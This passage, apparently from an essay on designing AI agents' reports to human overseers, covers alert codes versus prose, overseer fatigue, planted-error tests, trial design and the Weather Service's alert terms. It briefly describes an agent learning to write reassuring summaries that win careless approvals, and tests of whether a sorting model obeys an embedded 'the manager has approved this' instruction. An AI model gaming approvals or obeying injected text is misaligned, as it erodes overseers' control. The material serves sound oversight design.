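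Codes can help people sort alerts, though they can't reduce the number of false ones. If 12 of the 58 alerts have the code SERIOUS and 7 of those are real, while only 2 of the other 46 are, the overseer knows to start with the 12. If SERIOUS alerts are no more likely to be real than the others, the code doesn't help the overseer choose.

### How oversight wears down the overseer

Attention also fades over weeks and months. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more an automated system does by itself, the less people practice the skills they need when it fails. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge, who called this an "irony of automation" in 1983, and on research into clinical software, including Ancker and colleagues' 2017 study of how workload and repeated alerts affect alert fatigue.

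They also describe how the problem can reinforce itself. A tired overseer approves plans that read smoothly. If the developer trains on those approvals as signs of success, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which encourage more careless approvals. Fixed terms might slow this down, since an agent can't make PAUSED sound more reassuring, but it could still learn which codes people approve without checking.

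One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to read, while an agent asks someone to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do this. Their paper is a position paper, and they take many of their remedies from other kinds of work.

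Some of those remedies would be easy to add to a reporting system:

- Plant known errors in the agent's reports and count how many the overseer catches.
- Track whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same.
- Track whether people still ask for more information when the stakes rise.
- Group related actions so that people can review them together.
- Have the overseer record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
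- Enforce breaks, and move people between tasks.

Planted errors are the most direct test of whether an overseer is missing problems, because real problems are too rare to show this quickly. The controller must block the planted action even if the overseer approves it. Ten planted errors are too few to measure one person's performance precisely. An overseer who catches eight might have a long-run rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the company should combine results across a team or several months. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance. Overseers who fear this may learn only to look attentive.

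HEM's fatigue rule has that weakness. Sato proposes a "readiness score" from 0 to 1, a weighted average of five parts: response speed (25%), variety of decisions (20%), written reasons where the system recommends them (20%), time in the session (20%) and signs of emotional strain (15%). The controller imposes the rest period when the score falls below 0.40 and another warning sign appears, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each.

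A manager early in a shift who has just approved ten identical requests in under three seconds each, without writing reasons, scores 0 on the first three parts and 1 on the last two. The total is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, so the manager has to rest. If the manager pastes "looks fine" into every box for reasons, the total rises to 0.55 and the approvals continue. The speed part compares people with their own pace earlier in the session, so someone who rushes from the start may look normal. This proposal is untested, and a company that tries it should check the score against planted errors before using it to block anyone.

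### A trial of prose, codes and both

No experiment described so far compares free text with a controlled vocabulary for people overseeing agents. A company could run one by randomly assigning overseers to three groups. The first would read prose, the second codes and numbers, and the third codes followed by a prose explanation.

All three groups should get the same cases and facts. If the prose omits the number of accounts, the trial will measure the effect of that omission rather than the effect of the format. Everyone also needs access to the same records, so someone who doubts a report can check it. People should stay in one group throughout, because learning the codes would change how they read prose later.

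Each overseer might handle 60 reports, of which 10 contain a real problem. That rate is close to the 9 in 58 above, because people who expect a problem in every second report will read more carefully than they would at work. Among the 10, a few should fit no code and a few should come with a bad recommendation. The overseers should repeat the exercise after a few weeks, when the novelty has worn off.

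There are four things to measure:

- Missed problems: the overseer lets through something that needed a change.
- Wrong interventions: the overseer stops or changes work that was fine.
- Time to decision, including any time spent checking records.
- Recall of the reason: an hour later, the overseer explains in their own words why the agent stopped.

Recall matters because an overseer can make the right choice by following the agent's recommendation without knowing the reason for it, and then be unable to explain the choice to a colleague who asks. Whoever scores the recall answers shouldn't know which group they came from. A multiple-choice quiz listing the codes would favour the people who had been reading codes all day.

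The trial needs more people than most teams would guess. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed problems from 20% to 10%. A standard approximation gives the number of problem reports per group:

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.2\times0.8+0.1\times0.9)}{(0.2-0.1)^2}\approx196$$

With 10 problems each, that is about 20 overseers per group. But decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.1, each group needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many overseers, or about 38. A smaller company could still run the trial to find confusing terms, but it shouldn't conclude that one group did better because of a few missed problems.

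The best format also depends on what mistakes cost. The results below are invented, and count each wrong intervention as five minutes.

| Format | Missed | Wrong interventions | Reading time | Total if a miss costs 20 minutes | Total if a miss costs 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 2 | 8 | 90 min | 170 min | 330 min |
| Codes | 3 | 6 | 30 min | 120 min | 360 min |
| Codes with prose | 1 | 6 | 90 min | 140 min | 220 min |

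On these figures, the company should use codes alone where mistakes are minor, even though that format misses the most problems, and add prose where mistakes are serious. It should decide how serious each kind of mistake is before it sees the results, or people will be tempted to choose ratings that favour the format they like.

Prose alone would be the best choice if codes made people stop reading. The evidence would be that overseers given both codes and prose missed problems that the prose explained clearly but the code got wrong, while overseers given only prose caught them. Codes alone would be best if they saved time without causing more misses on cases that fit no code. The combination would be best if the explanation helped on those cases without also leading people to accept more of the agent's bad recommendations. Given what Steyvers and colleagues found about explanation length,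 that last condition is the most likely to fail.

### When another model reads the report first

If a model sorts the reports before anyone sees them, the company can test it on thousands of cases overnight, and recall of the terms no longer matters. Missed problems and wrong interventions still do. Unlike human readers, who will misread a term in different ways, copies of one model may all misread it in the same way, so a single confusing code could send every affected report to the wrong queue.

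The test should therefore run each report several times and count how often the destination changes. It should include reports whose text contains an instruction, such as "the manager has approved this", to see whether the model follows it. It should also include the people who receive the sorting model's output. A model that routes 99% of reports correctly may still do harm if it replaces the agent's explanation with a summary that omits the one sentence the overseer needed.

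The case for codes is stronger here because ordinary software can do most of the routing. The person at the end is then the main reader of the prose, and the model reads it only where no code fits.

### Signs that a term needs attention

Once the vocabulary is in use, the monthly counts will show some of its faults.

An unused term may describe something that never happens, or something the agent fails to recognise. The two look identical in the usage counts, so before deleting the term, the team should give the agent a few test cases where it is the right one. Some terms, such as those for emergencies, should be rare, and a year without use is not a sufficient reason to remove them.

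A term that covers nearly everything may be too broad. If 85% of reports use CONFLICTING-RECORDS, the team should read a random sample and note what overseers did with each report. If the overseers always asked the same colleague to check the owner, the term is fine and the company has a lot of conflicting records. If a third of the reports led to calls to a branch office, those reports need their own code.

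Changes in what a label means are harder to see, because the totals can stay the same. Suppose the old model labelled 50 of 100 test cases "cannot" and the other 50 "do not know", and after an update 20 cases moved from each label to the other. The monthly chart would look the same even though 40% of the cases had new labels. The team can find such changes by comparing the two versions' labels case by case on the settled cases it already uses to check a new version's calibration. A person then has to decide which version was right, because a change may be an improvement.

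Readers' understanding of the terms can also drift. Overseers who see SERIOUS on many harmless reports may start treating it as MINOR, despite its published definition. A short quiz can detect this. The National Weather Service, the US forecasting agency, wrote survey questions that ask people to choose the correct definition of "advisory" and "watch" from a list. A company could add a second question asking what the reader would do next.

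### The long goodbye to "advisory"

The National Weather Service's three main alert terms illustrate how hard a fixed vocabulary is to revise. It uses "watch" for a possible threat to life or property, "warning" for one that is happening or about to happen, and "advisory" for something less serious that is happening or about to happen. The terms combine likelihood and severity, so a watch can sound milder than an advisory even when the possible event is far worse.

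The National Weather Service has spent more than a decade on the problem. In the winter of 2012–13, it tried out plain descriptions beside its 14 kinds of winter alert (Insurance Journal, 2013). In later focus groups for the agency, a participant in Maryland had forgotten the difference between the three terms, while one in Texas had known the words since elementary school. People can easily mistake familiarity with a word for knowledge of its meaning.

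In November 2020, the National Weather Service decided to replace "advisory" headlines with plain language but keep "watch" and "warning". It explained in a public notice that people often confused "advisory" with "watch", which could affect how they prepared.

The National Weather Service's new alert design pairs a stable code for software with a headline people can understand without looking up its terms. In the Service's *Hazard Simplification Project*, a set of answers to common questions, a wind advisory's machine-readable code changes from WI.Y to WI.S, and the alert keeps its fixed sections for what, where, when and impacts. The headline would start with the hazard in capitals, as in "SNOW: Hazardous travel in snow and blowing snow from 9AM to 8PM", an example from the Service's *Advisory & Special Weather Statement transitioning to plain language*.

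But six years after the decision, the National Weather Service still uses the old term in public. Its *Public Information Statement 23-49* (2023) gave 2025 as the earliest start date for the change, and the agency later moved that to 2026 to allow for public outreach, software changes and partners' adjustments. *Winter Weather Advisory Continues Until Tomorrow* (Huntsman, 2026) reported that parts of Utah were under a winter weather advisory on 4 December 2026. The agency hasn't announced that it has dropped the plan.

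The terms are hard to revise partly because other organisations build on them. The National Weather Service commissioned a survey, described in its *NWS Hazard Simplification Project* (2017), to find out how deeply the words were embedded in laws, policies and operating procedures. The codes also become outdated. In September 2026, the agency sought comments in *Public Information Statement 26-62* (2026) on whether to discontinue the code format that the new headlines were supposed to keep.

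Removing "advisory" might not fix the worst confusion, which is between "watch" and "warning", because both of those terms are staying. Carrier Management (2024) reported on a survey in four southern states in which nearly half of respondents couldn't accurately define a tornado warning, and many mistook it for a watch.

Some revisions take less time. The Weather Service renamed its wind chill watches and warnings as extreme cold alerts in October 2024, according to WYDaily's *National Weather Service Revises Watches, Warnings and Advisories for Cold* (2024). Renaming one hazard is much easier than removing a category used throughout the system.

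### Changing a term safely

A company with one agent and twenty overseers can revise its vocabulary much faster than the Weather Service can, but only until other teams build queues, charts and contracts around the codes. It should test the codes with readers before then and keep a few rules for later changes.

Every report should include the versions of both the vocabulary and the model. If the team splits CONFLICTING-RECORDS into OWNER-CONFLICT and OUTDATED-COPY, old reports keep their old code, and software counts the two new codes together for charts that cover both periods. The team should never give a retired name a new meaning, because an overseer back from leave will read it the old way. It should also avoid changing the model and the vocabulary in the same week, or it won't know which one caused a jump in the figures.

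A team can change wording more freely than codes. Software could keep OWNER-CONFLICT for routing and counting, and show the overseer a headline in the Weather Service's style: "OWNER CONFLICT: 312 accounts on hold, decision needed by 20:00". If new staff taking the quiz think "on hold" means that someone else is already dealing with the conflict, the team can rewrite the headline that afternoon without changing any queues.
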